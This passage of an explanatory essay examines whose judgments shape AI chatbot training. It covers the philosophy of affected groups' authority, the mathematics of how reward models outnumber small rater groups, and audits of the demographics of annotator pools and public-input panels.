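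Few philosophers in this tradition think that suffering automatically makes people wise. Tilton (2024) points out in *That's Above My Paygrade* that some marginalized people sincerely accept the ideologies that oppress them. Most standpoint theorists hold that experience brings an advantage, but that achieving a standpoint takes critical reflection. Tilton and Toole both hold that outsiders can achieve a standpoint too, and Tilton considers the opposite view an excuse for ignorance. A developer could therefore train non-disabled annotators to recognize ableist remarks, though somebody would first have to learn from disabled people which remarks those are.

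The blog post *Being marginalized doesn't make you smarter* (Love of All Wisdom, 2026) objects that oppression can also make people's views less accurate, since it often deprives them of education. It adds that Friedrich Engels, who was bourgeois, understood capitalism better than most workers did, at least if Marx was right about it. This is a good objection to trusting oppressed people about society in general, but a weaker one to trusting them about their own treatment. For example, a woman who has needed help with washing all her life may know nothing about the prognosis for motor neurone disease and still be right about how the remark on dignity sounds.

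Slavery doesn't fit the argument from experience well, because Chamberlain lists it among the egregious cases whose injustice outsiders can largely understand without help. Many white Virginians evidently did not understand it, but they lacked a motive to stop more than they lacked insight. The argument is stronger for subtler harms, such as a friendly remark about autism that autistic people find insulting, and these are closer to what annotators typically judge.

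### Why affected people might have a right to a say

The complaint about legitimacy reflects an old idea, the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the law code of the emperor Justinian, and its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he worried about its implications. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should be able to take part in US elections.

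The political philosopher Robert Goodin took that implication seriously in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). According to a summary on the blog Knowledge Should Be Free (2021), Goodin argues that countries normally define their electorates by territory or shared history because people who share these tend to affect one another. But the effects are what matter, and they often cross borders. For example, a government's fishing quota binds only its own fishermen but also affects foreign ones.

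A rival to the all-affected principle gives a say only to those whom a decision binds. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, argue that even the best version of this rival has serious difficulties and needs the all-affected principle as a supplement. It would also be of little use to someone complaining about a chatbot, since a chatbot's answers don't bind anyone. The all-affected principle fits better, but a critic has to extend it, because Dahl and Goodin both wrote about governments. Fung and Gray note that other theorists apply the all-affected principle to companies.

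Those theorists also disagree about how much influence each person should have. Some would give everyone above a threshold an equal vote, while others would make influence proportional to what each person has at stake. Under the second rule, a man with motor neurone disease should have more influence over decisions about assisted dying than a healthy 30-year-old. That conflicts with the random sample in Coyne's authority model, where he is as likely as anyone else to get a seat. Developers who promise to be democratic would have to choose between the two.

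### Who counts as affected

Abolition also affected slaveholders, since it threatened their wealth, and they knew better than anyone what losing it would be like. The philosopher David Borman, whom Chamberlain criticizes, holds that all people are authorities on their own interests, which would seem to include planters. Chamberlain replies by citing men who complain that women are taking their jobs. Only the men know how that loss feels, but it doesn't follow a long series of related injustices, and it may hurt partly because they are used to winning. He would trust the women's judgment over the men's.

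Warren's *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* limits the principle to essential interests in self-development and self-determination. An enslaved person had both at stake, whereas an owner mostly had property at stake. Even if slaveholders and enslaved people had all had equal votes, the slaveholders would have lost in some places. In South Carolina in 1860, enslaved people outnumbered slaveholders by about fifteen to one, though counting the slaveholders' families would narrow that ratio.

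Warren's reply depends on a judgment about which interests are essential, which raises a harder objection. Deciding who is affected is itself a moral decision, and someone has to make it before the affected people have been identified. Goodin found a circularity even where nobody disputes the morals, because who is actually affected depends on what the voters decide and so can't be used to choose the voters. He proposed including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. But since almost anything could come up for decision, he concluded that this would give "virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere." *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but argues that under it the principle can't be used to set the boundaries it was meant to set.

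The best reply is to use the principle more modestly, as what Fung and Gray describe as a tripwire: when a decision harms people who have no influence over it, someone should investigate. That doesn't require a complete list of those affected. People can argue over whether an answer about assisted dying affects doctors, heirs or religious believers, but there is little room to doubt that it affects people who rely on daily care. Enslaved people were not a borderline case in the debates over slavery either. Still, this approach only works if someone is prepared to regard the harm as harm, which is often what people dispute about animals or embryos.

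### Whether members can speak for their group

If a pool has only one disabled annotator, that person might support Not Dead Yet UK or agree with Duckworth, and the developer would get opposite advice on legalization depending on which. This is a decisive objection to treating one member as the group's voice, but a weaker objection to including several, because the extent of their disagreement is worth knowing. People who disagree about the law may also agree about a model's answer. A disabled supporter of assisted dying could well dislike the suggestion that needing help to wash is undignified, and a developer could find out by asking people on both sides.

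Oppression may also have shaped what members of the group are willing to accept. In Action Network's *Oppose the Assisted Dying Bill!*, disabled campaigners argue that the British government consistently fails to help disabled people live, and that it should not rush to help them die before they have that support. On this view, some people who say they want the option of an assisted death might mainly want better care. In a Scottish poll commissioned by Not Dead Yet UK, 62 percent agreed that disabled people who struggle to get support may be more likely to seek assisted dying, according to The Canary.

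The worry is reasonable, but it is dangerous because outsiders can use it to dismiss any judgment they dislike, just as slaveholders claimed to know what was good for enslaved people. It also applies to the outsiders' own judgments, since non-disabled annotators may have absorbed the idea that dependence is shameful. A better response than overruling people is to let them discuss the question among themselves, as the women in Fricker's example did, and to ask what they would want if good care were available.

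Members of an affected group who become judges may also be unlike the rest of the group. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò describes a freelance journalist who offered him a story because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. She had in mind people from a poor, segregated neighborhood. Táíwò, a professor whose parents immigrated as skilled workers, had not grown up in such a place either. He writes that if he had, the two of them would probably not have been on the phone. He calls the usual result "elite capture," in which a group's most advantaged members control what others do on its behalf.

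Annotation work selects people in a similar way. It tends to require an internet connection, spare hours and the ability to use a screen, so few of the disabled people who do it will be in the last months of a terminal illness. Campaign groups can also be unrepresentative. In the poll for Dignity in Dying, only 8 percent of disabled people thought disability rights groups should oppose legalization for the terminally ill, while 46 percent wanted the groups to stay neutral. A survey cited by My Death, My Decision, which also campaigns for legalization, found that 84 percent of 140 British disability rights organizations took no public position. A developer who consulted only the most vocal organizations would get a poor idea of what the movement or its members think.

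Táíwò concedes that deferring to whoever is in the room is often better than what came before, but he proposes building different rooms. When residents of Flint, Michigan, reported foul-smelling tap water in 2014, officials insisted that it was safe. The residents found scientists with laboratories, handed out sampling kits to neighbors and proved the official report wrong, without needing anyone to defer to their feelings. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to have disabled people help choose the questions and design the tests, rather than only rank answers to other people's questions.

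### Those who cannot speak

Some people with advanced dementia or severe brain damage can't rate an answer about their own deaths. Fung and Gray mention a passive form of influence that might suit these people, in which rules require decision makers to review how a decision affects certain interests. A developer could require that every answer about ending life support be checked for its effect on patients who can't communicate.

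Someone still has to do the checking. Borman counts the families of people with Down syndrome among those best placed to judge the value of those lives, and relatives are likely to know more than strangers who underestimate that value. But relatives also have their own interests. A son who has cared for his mother for ten years may be exhausted or stand to inherit her house. Developers could reduce the bias by consulting several kinds of proxy, such as relatives, nurses and people in the early stages of her illness. This would improve the evidence about what harms her, but she would not have authorized any of them to decide for her.

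## The mathematics of a reward model with a missing group

How much a group can influence a reward model's scores depends on its share of the rater pool and on the formula that turns raters' choices into scores.

### Fitting one score to many choices

Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things that people compare in pairs. If answers A and B have scores *r*_A and *r*_B, then

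P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives about 73 percent, and a gap of 3 gives about 95 percent. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to both scores does not change it, and the scores have no natural zero.

Training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as the formula can make them. For a single pair of answers, the fit is best when the predicted share of choices for A equals the actual share, *p*, which makes the gap between the two scores ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The calculation uses no information about who made which choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this approach treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth.

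### A worked example

Take the autistic adult who asks a chatbot about a recent diagnosis. Answer A includes the cheerful line about autism being a gift, and answer B is plainer. Suppose that non-autistic raters choose A 73 percent of the time and autistic raters choose it 10 percent of the time. (These figures are invented.) If autistic raters make up a share *s* of the pool and everyone judges equally often, the share of choices for A is

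*p* = 0.73(1 − *s*) + 0.10*s*

| Autistic share of pool | Choices for A | Score gap in A's favor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.0% | 0.99 |
| 1% | 72.4% | 0.96 |
| 5% | 69.9% | 0.84 |
| 20% | 60.4% | 0.42 |
| 36.5% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 50% | 41.5% | −0.34 |

A reward model fitted to the autistic raters alone would score B 2.20 higher than A. In the pooled model, B scores higher than A only when autistic raters exceed about 36.5 percent of the pool. Even if they chose B every time, they would need to be about 31.5 percent of the pool.

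Proportional sampling therefore ensures that a group is included, but the group can still be outnumbered. If autistic people were 5 percent of the population, a representative pool would reduce the gap from 0.99 to 0.84, and the chatbot would still learn to prefer the cheerful line. With autistic raters included, the developer could notice that one group chose A far less often than everyone else, but only if someone recorded who chose what. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) notes that developers typically collect comparisons without keeping annotator identifiers. Without identifiers, this pool looks the same as one in which every kind of rater chooses A about 70 percent of the time.

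A small group can still change the result when other raters barely prefer one answer. If non-autistic raters chose A only 52 percent of the time, autistic raters would need to be 4.8 percent of the pool to reverse the order. Proportional sampling therefore helps most with answers that outsiders find unremarkable and least with those they like.

The next stage of training can magnify a small gap, even though developers usually penalize the chatbot for straying from its original behavior. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues describe, this stage multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(*k* × gap), where *k* is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer at the start and *k* is 5, it will give A 99.3 percent of the time when autistic raters are absent and 98.5 percent when they make up 5 percent of the pool.

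Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that, with no penalty, a 51–49 split among raters leads the chatbot to give the majority's answer every time. They call this extreme case preference collapse, and argue that the usual penalty can also produce it by passing on the original model's biases. Their alternative penalty makes the chatbot give answers in proportion to the preferences that the reward model has learned. That works well when someone asks for a drink suggestion, because some people like coffee and others tea. It would help less here, because the chatbot would still give the cheerful line about 70 percent of the time.

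### Borda count

When a question has more than two possible answers, as most do, raters' pooled choices behave like a voting system called Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which here is the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to another picked at random.

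The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each answer any score. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate matches its average actual win rate. Since the predicted rate rises with the score, answers with higher win rates must have higher scores. Real reward models are trained on sparse data and have to generalize, so they follow the rule only approximately.

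Under Borda count, whether one answer outranks another can depend on a third. Suppose every rater chooses consistently, with non-autistic raters preferring A to B and autistic raters preferring B to A. With only these two answers, B wins if autistic raters make up more than half the pool. Suppose a third answer, C, is a vague reply that non-autistic raters rank last and autistic raters rank between B and A. Everyone prefers B to C, but only non-autistic raters prefer A to C, so B now wins once autistic raters exceed a third of the pool. If C is instead a clumsier version of A that everyone ranks just below A, the threshold rises to two-thirds.

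The outcome therefore depends partly on which answers the developer included in the comparison. Halpern and colleagues explain that language models tend to produce many near-copies of a few answers, which can distort the scores. If a model writes a dozen versions of the cheerful line, autistic raters may lose for reasons that have nothing to do with anyone's preferences.

Raters can also gain by lying about their preferences under Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. When the vague reply is an option and autistic raters make up 45 percent of the pool, B wins. The other 55 percent could make A win instead by pretending to prefer the vague reply to B.

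Halpern and colleagues add that Borda count favors broadly accepted answers over polarizing ones. This can protect a sizable minority from an answer it hates, but it does nothing for an absent group, whose most hated answer may look like a harmless compromise. Some developers also combine several judgments by majority vote before fitting the scores. This replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. With enough raters per comparison, A would win the vote and the labels would be identical whether autistic raters were absent or made up 5 percent of the pool.

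### What choices leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. The high-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves the majority a little time but may leave poorer students unaware of a way to afford college.

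Suppose that 80 percent of students lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and the poorer 20 percent gain 50. Mentioning it then produces an average gain of 9.2. If the poorer students gained only 2, mentioning it would produce an average loss of 0.4. Yet if all students choose what is best for them, both cases produce the same 80–20 split. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always use choices alone to rank answers by their average benefit.

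Choices contain a little information about intensity if people who care more choose more consistently. But someone who already picks B 99 times in 100 has almost no way to register a stronger objection. In the autism example, raising support for B from 90 to 100 percent lowered the required share of the pool only from 36.5 to 31.5 percent, no matter how much the cheerful line might hurt.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss of welfare. They define distortion as the best average benefit that any chatbot could provide, divided by the average benefit that the trained chatbot does provide, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means no loss. Benefits run from 0 to 1, and each person follows a personal Bradley–Terry formula in which a number, β, determines how reliably choices reflect benefits. If each person makes one comparison, no method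 can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible answers. At β = 5, where people choose a maximally better answer 99.3 percent of the time, the limit is about 2.5.

The proof uses a small group with a lot at stake. In a version with β = 5, about a fifth of people get a benefit of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the others. The rest get 0.1 from each ordinary answer and nothing from the special one. The minority's strong preference offsets the majority's weak one, so every comparison splits about 50–50. The special answer has an average benefit of 0.20, against 0.08 for the others, but the comparisons don't reveal which answer it is. If there are many ordinary answers, any method will usually pick one of them.

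Standard RLHF does worse than the limit. Gölz and colleagues found that its distortion can grow exponentially with β when training has to keep the chatbot close to its original behavior. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average, and it achieves the limit exactly. These results assume that the raters are a random sample of the population. If the minority were absent from the example above, the special answer would win only 38 percent of its comparisons and rank last, so even the best method would push the chatbot away from it.

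One response is to ask people for numerical ratings of benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to these ratings by ordinary least squares recovers the average. But people may use the scale differently or exaggerate, and the researchers warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. For example, a Virginia planter in 1832 would have reported a very strong preference for keeping slavery.

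*ResponseRank* (2025) tests response times, annotators' own ratings of preference strength, and agreement between annotators as signs of how strongly people prefer an answer. Agreement was a reliable signal in its experiments, but it is a poor one for an outnumbered group. When a few people object fiercely to a popular answer, they reduce agreement, which makes the preference look weak.

### Reweighting

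A developer who knows which raters belong to a group can give their judgments more weight. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) describes the standard method, which sets each annotator's weight to the group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. If autistic people were 5 percent of the population and 1 percent of the pool, each autistic annotator would get a weight of 5. In the worked example, this reduces the gap from 0.96 to 0.84, exactly as proportional sampling would, and A still wins.

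Reversing the order takes more than proportional weight, which the InstructGPT team suggested for text that disproportionately affects a minority. Suppose 50 of 1,000 raters are autistic and the developer wants them to count for 40 percent of the total. Each gets a weight of 8, and everyone else gets 0.63. B now leads by 0.09, but the result leans heavily on 50 people. Statisticians measure the loss of precision by the effective sample size:

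*n*_eff = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Here that is 1,000² / 3,579, or about 279. The weighted pool is roughly as informative as 279 equally weighted raters, and B's lead is so small that it could easily be due to chance. The formula also doesn't establish that 40 percent is the right figure. The developer has to decide how much say the group should have on each question.

Weighting can greatly reduce a sample's effective size, even when the aim is only to match a population. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, examined a global survey of attitudes to AI with an average of 1,075 respondents per wave. After weighting by country, gender and age to match the world's population, the effective sample size averaged 189.

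Weighting cannot correct for a group with no raters in the pool. The standard formula would divide by the group's share of the pool, which is zero, and there are no judgments to weight. Hadfield and Konya call such gaps uncorrectable, and their figure of 189 covers only the categories with at least one respondent.

Weighting also assumes that the group members in the pool resemble those outside it. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) notes that weighting corrects the mix of categories but not the differences within each category, such as those between disabled people who can do annotation work and those too ill for it.

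### Separate reward models

Developers can avoid averaging preferences across groups by fitting a separate reward model to each group. *PAFO* (2026) first trains a model on everyone's choices, which mostly captures the majority's preferences, and then trains a copy further on the minority's choices. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test in which separate models raised overall accuracy from 46.9 to 67.9 percent and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

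These methods require the developer to know, or work out, which raters belong together. Siththaranjan and colleagues detect disagreement without that information. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores, which widens where raters conflict, and the developer can favor answers whose worst plausible score is still acceptable. They tested it on data that mixed two rating instructions, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25 percent of prompts designed to elicit one, whereas the most cautious version of their model did so for 13 percent, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. But an absent group's objections don't widen the range, so this method would not detect them.

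The developer also has to decide which group's reward model to use for which answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proposes giving different users different answers. Its algorithm learns from one comparison per person and, with enough data, achieves the best possible distortion limit for every listed group at once, even if the groups overlap. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Smaller groups require more data. A group at 1 percent of the population needs about five times as many comparisons as one at 5 percent, and a group at zero percent gets no guarantee.

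Tailoring answers to the person asking works better for questions about coffee than for many moral questions, where the asker is often not the person affected. If a manager asks how to talk to an autistic employee, the algorithm would choose an answer preferred by people similar to the manager.

### Protecting the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) keep a single chatbot but change its goal. They prove that under a single reward model, a group's shortfall has a minimum size, which grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks. Their method sorts raters into groups by which of several reward models best predicts their choices, refitting the models as it sorts. At each training step, it finds the group that the current chatbot serves worst and adjusts the chatbot to raise that group's score.

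The test used two equal groups of raters simulated by GPT-4. The resulting chatbot beat the original model 57.5 percent of the time by the first group's preferences and 60 percent by the second's. A chatbot trained on a single reward model beat it 56 and 52 percent of the time. The gain was modest, and neither group in the test was outnumbered.

Deciding which group is worst off is difficult because the scores have no natural zero. In the autism example, if B's score is set to 0 for both groups, A's score is −2.20 for autistic raters, and the method chooses B to protect them. If A's score is set to 0 instead, B's score is −0.99 for non-autistic raters, and the method chooses A to protect them. The raters' choices are the same in both cases, so a developer needs a further assumption to compare the groups, and that assumption can decide the result.

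The rule also protects whichever group has the lowest score, whether or not its complaint is reasonable. *APPA* (2026) objects that the rule ignores the other groups' scores at each step and that learning may stall once the worst-off group improves, although plain averaging can hide that a group is badly served.

The method also works poorly when the worst-off group is small. Chakraborty and colleagues ran an experiment on film reviews in which a minority of 20 percent preferred concise reviews and the majority preferred positive ones. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated it with smaller minorities and reported in *SharedRep-RLHF* that the minority needs a share of about 20 percent before its results come close to the majority's. The method learns a group's preferences only from that group's choices, so fewer choices mean larger errors.

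The replacement method assumes that all groups share the same underlying traits, such as a liking for brevity or for a positive tone, but in different proportions. It learns the traits from everyone's choices and estimates each group's proportions from that group's own choices. In a film-review test with a 1 percent minority, the method raised the minority's average score from 0.59 to 0.69, compared with the 0.81 that training on the minority's true preferences would have given. On school mathematics problems, it raised the score for a 5 percent minority from 0.14 to 0.29, against a possible 0.41, but the older method did slightly better on these problems with minorities of 15 and 20 percent.

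The researchers invented the groups in these tests, and in both tests the minority shared one of its two preferences with the majority. Pooling should help less when other people rarely react to the trait that matters to a group. If non-autistic raters don't notice condescension about autism, their choices will contain little information about it, however many of them a developer hires. If the pool has no autistic raters, the method has no data for estimating how much autistic people mind it.

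## Audits of annotator pools and public panels

Nobody outside the AI companies can tell whether autistic people are missing from the rater pools used for current chatbots. The fullest public accounts of such pools date from 2022. Researchers who have since audited published annotation work found that most of it does not describe the annotators in any detail.

### OpenAI's contractors

Of the 19 annotators who answered OpenAI's survey for InstructGPT (2022), 14 were under 35 and 17 had a university degree. About half described themselves as Southeast Asian, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans. Two years earlier, 21 annotators on OpenAI's summarization project had answered a similar survey, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes them as more likely to be white and American. Pools can differ this much between two projects at one company, so the 2022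 figures are a poor guide to today's pools. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers disclose, found no further information about annotators for GPT-4 or OpenAI's later work.

OpenAI's instructions also limited what any annotator could contribute. When annotators labeled training data, the company told them to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed that order for the final evaluation, where harmlessness included not denigrating particular groups. In close calls, annotators still had to judge which answer was more likely to harm the end user, whom the instructions described as the person most affected. But when a user asks how to compliment a blind colleague, the person most affected is the colleague. A blind annotator who followed the training instructions might have had to prefer an answer she disliked.

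Only about 1 percent of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for a moral judgment, so most of what it learned about treating people decently probably came from requests for stories, emails and summaries.

### How screening for agreement removes a view

OpenAI screened candidates with a soft cutoff of 75 percent agreement with its researchers on two tasks, flagging sensitive text and ranking answers. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of reinforcement learning from human feedback, lists agreement with other annotators and agreement with experts as the two standard criteria for screening. Screening helps because some candidates misread the instructions or click at random. But a low agreement score can't show whether a candidate was careless or noticed something the researchers missed.

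Suppose a screening test has 100 items, 20 of them about disability, and candidates need to match the researchers on 75. Most candidates match them 80 percent of the time on everything. One candidate in 20 is a disabled person who objects to remarks that the researchers consider harmless, and so matches them on only 20 percent of the disability items. These objectors score 68 on average, while everyone else scores 80. About 91 percent of the other candidates pass, but only about 5 percent of the objectors do. The objectors' share falls from 5 percent of the candidates to about 0.3 percent of the pool, even though nobody set out to exclude them. (These figures are invented.)

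Disabled candidates who share the researchers' view pass the screening as easily as anyone else. The developer may therefore end up with several disabled annotators who all approve of a cheerful line about autism, and conclude that disabled people in general don't mind it.

The effect of screening on InstructGPT is unknown. OpenAI used a soft cutoff, also considered how well candidates wrote answers to sensitive prompts, and published no pass rates by group. One result suggests that screening did not greatly distort annotators' overall preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes a second group of annotators, who came from the same vendors but had not taken the screening test or produced any training data. They preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the original annotators did. However, InstructGPT was so much better at following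 instructions that most people would have preferred it regardless of how they judged a remark on disability.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic recruited US workers for an early assistant through Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn, largely using their own ideas of what was helpful or harmful. Anthropic did not screen them for agreement with its researchers. They agreed only about 63 percent of the time, so a 75 percent cutoff would probably have removed many of them.

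The company instead selected workers by their writing. It looked at the roughly 20 most prolific people on Mechanical Turk, who had supplied about 80 percent of the data, and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. This avoids penalizing dissent, but it favors people who write fluent English quickly and may disadvantage someone with a learning disability whose judgment is sound. A pool that relies so heavily on 20 people will also miss most small groups.

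Workers could indicate how strongly they preferred a reply, which would have helped show how much they cared, since choices alone don't. But Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight, so a worker who found a reply deeply insulting counted the same as one who found it rather long-winded.

Anthropic paid 324 US workers to try to provoke harmful replies from its language models. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) compares these workers with the census and finds that 66 percent had a college degree, against 32.9 percent of the population. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80 percent of the attacks, so the dataset mainly contains harms that those 50 people thought of.

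*LaMDA* (2022), which describes an early Google chatbot model, reports demographic data, including disability and sexual orientation, for 116 people who rated answers for safety. Even a company that can't hire raters by demographic criteria can survey them afterward and publish the totals, which would at least let outsiders see which groups were missing.

### What researchers report about annotators

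Academic papers are easier to audit than companies. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined papers published at leading language-technology venues between 2018 and 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for 34 terms, such as "human evaluation," and ended up with 1,603 papers describing 2,667 annotation tasks. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract 26 kinds of detail about each task from the papers.

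To check the model, the researchers hand-coded 72 tasks from 41 other papers and settled their disagreements. The model matched the settled answers 79.9 percent of the time. Two people coding separately had matched each other 79.2 percent of the time, so the model was about as reliable as a person, though neither was very reliable on vaguely written papers.

| Detail reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 | All tasks |
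|---|---|---|---|
| Source of annotators | 86.9% | 91.7% | 90.4% |
| Annotator training | 12.9% | 21.0% | 18.7% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% | 6.2% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Most papers say whether annotators were students, crowdworkers or the researchers themselves, but little else about them. Papers gave information about annotators' politics for only 15 of the 2,667 tasks. Reporting has improved, but the researchers found no clear jump after 2022, when the field's main professional body introduced a checklist that asks about annotation. The true reporting rates may be lower than those in the table, because the search favored papers that emphasize their human annotation.

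The audit had no category for disability or sexual orientation, so it can't show how often papers mention either. A paper that omits its annotators' ages may still have had a good mix of ages, but readers can't check. By contrast, Kunilovskaya and colleagues single out a 2023 dataset by Haber and colleagues for its thorough reporting. It reports that fourteen annotators, two of whom identified as Chinese, labeled 15,000 online comments for attacks on people, with three annotators judging each comment.

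With that information, readers can estimate how often a comment attacking Chinese people would have gone to a Chinese annotator. If the team assigned the 14 annotators at random, about 60 percent of such comments would have gone to no Chinese annotators, and another 36 percent to just one, whom the other two annotators could outvote. Most papers don't report enough information for even this rough calculation.

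Annotators' demographics matter more for hate speech than for most subjects, because some readers belong to the group that a text is about or attacks. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hateful and abusive text in 36 languages. Researchers commonly use such datasets to train and test automatic filters. Of the 135, 78 report nothing about annotators' demographics. Age and gender are each reported for 33 datasets, but sexual orientation for only six, so for most of the datasets readers can't tell whether a gay person judged any of the homophobic posts. Seven mention annotators' earlier experience with the subject, social media or online abuse, so the number that cover experience of abuse itself may be smaller still.

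Forty-eight datasets in the survey settle disagreements by simple majority, and nine discard texts on which annotators disagreed. Discarding texts can remove a minority's view as effectively as screening people can. If only gay annotators recognize a coded insult, the post is dropped and a filter trained on the dataset never learns from it. Wang and colleagues warn that this practice can reinforce existing bias. They accept a single label where a project deliberately applies one definition of hate speech, but not where it aims to record the range of opinion.

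### PRISM and Community Alignment

Some researchers have recruited wider pools. In 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from many countries chatted with 21 language models and rated the answers. It links each person's ratings to a survey about their background and views, so researchers can see who preferred which answers. PRISM was meant for other researchers to use and did not itself change a chatbot.

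In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) compare PRISM with Community Alignment, a larger dataset they built at Meta. PRISM includes samples from the United States and Britain, totaling 473 people, that are balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Only about 1 percent of its comparisons are not in English. Community Alignment has 3,603 annotators from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and about two-thirds of its 233,319 comparisons are not in English. Meta hired the annotators through a data-labeling platform, and 2,215 of them form subsets balanced on the same three traits.

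Neither project recruited people because a particular question affected them, and neither balanced its samples by disability. Community Alignment makes disagreement easier to see because at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, but ten people are too few to include most small groups.

The Meta project also found a problem that better recruitment would not solve. The polling company YouGov surveyed nationally representative samples in the same five countries, 15,000 people in total. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests, and the researchers had selected three of the answers to reflect different values. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then put the same requests to 21 language models, whose English answers were so similar that they matched only 41 percent of people's preferences.

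This limits what annotators can express by choosing among a model's answers. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included one that leaned toward traditional or religious values only 15 percent of the time on average, so a religious annotator would usually have had no such answer to choose. Likewise, if all four answers to the autistic adult are versions of the cheerful line, recruiting autistic annotators will achieve little, because they can only pick the version they dislike least.

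Asking the model to write four answers that reflected diverse values raised the figure from 15 to 60 percent. Training two of Meta's Llama models toward a chosen set of values barely beat chance with ordinary answers, but with the more varied answers, the retrained models usually beat the originals 70 to 90 percent of the time. In these tests, another model, GPT-4o, picked the preferred answers and scored the results. The tests show that the choice of answers matters, but not how a chatbot would change if it learned from the 3,603 annotators.

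### Asking the public to write the rules

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked the public for principles rather than ratings. In their experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. The sample roughly matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes through Polis, a website that groups people by how they vote. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained a model on it.

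The model trained on the public's principles was about as helpful and as good at mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's own constitution. It showed less bias on a test covering nine characteristics, including disability. One of those principles was that answers should be more accessible and adaptable for people with disabilities. The organizers hadn't specifically recruited disabled people, so a general sample can sometimes protect a group without targeted recruitment.

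That protection depended on other people's support. Anthropic left out a statement that AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities because the two main groups of voters disagreed about it. Polis is designed to find statements that both sides accept, which stops one large bloc from dictating the result. But ten people in a sample of 1,000 are unlikely to form their own bloc. Their votes are spread among other blocs, so a rule that only they care about will probably fail.

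OpenAI began work on public input in 2023 by granting $100,000 to each of ten teams. In 2025, as part of what it calls collective alignment, it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank answers to contentious prompts, and recorded details such as their age, gender, education and country. The company compared their rankings with the principles in its Model Spec. It adopted some changes that participants' answers suggested and rejected or postponed others, such as allowing more sexual content for adults.

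This exercise led to changes in a document, and OpenAI decided which changes to accept. People took part as members of a broad public, not because a question affected them. A panel of 1,000 might include ten people who use a wheelchair, enough to learn something from. But nobody can separate their answers from the other 990 unless the survey records who uses a wheelchair.

### The move to experts and AI feedback

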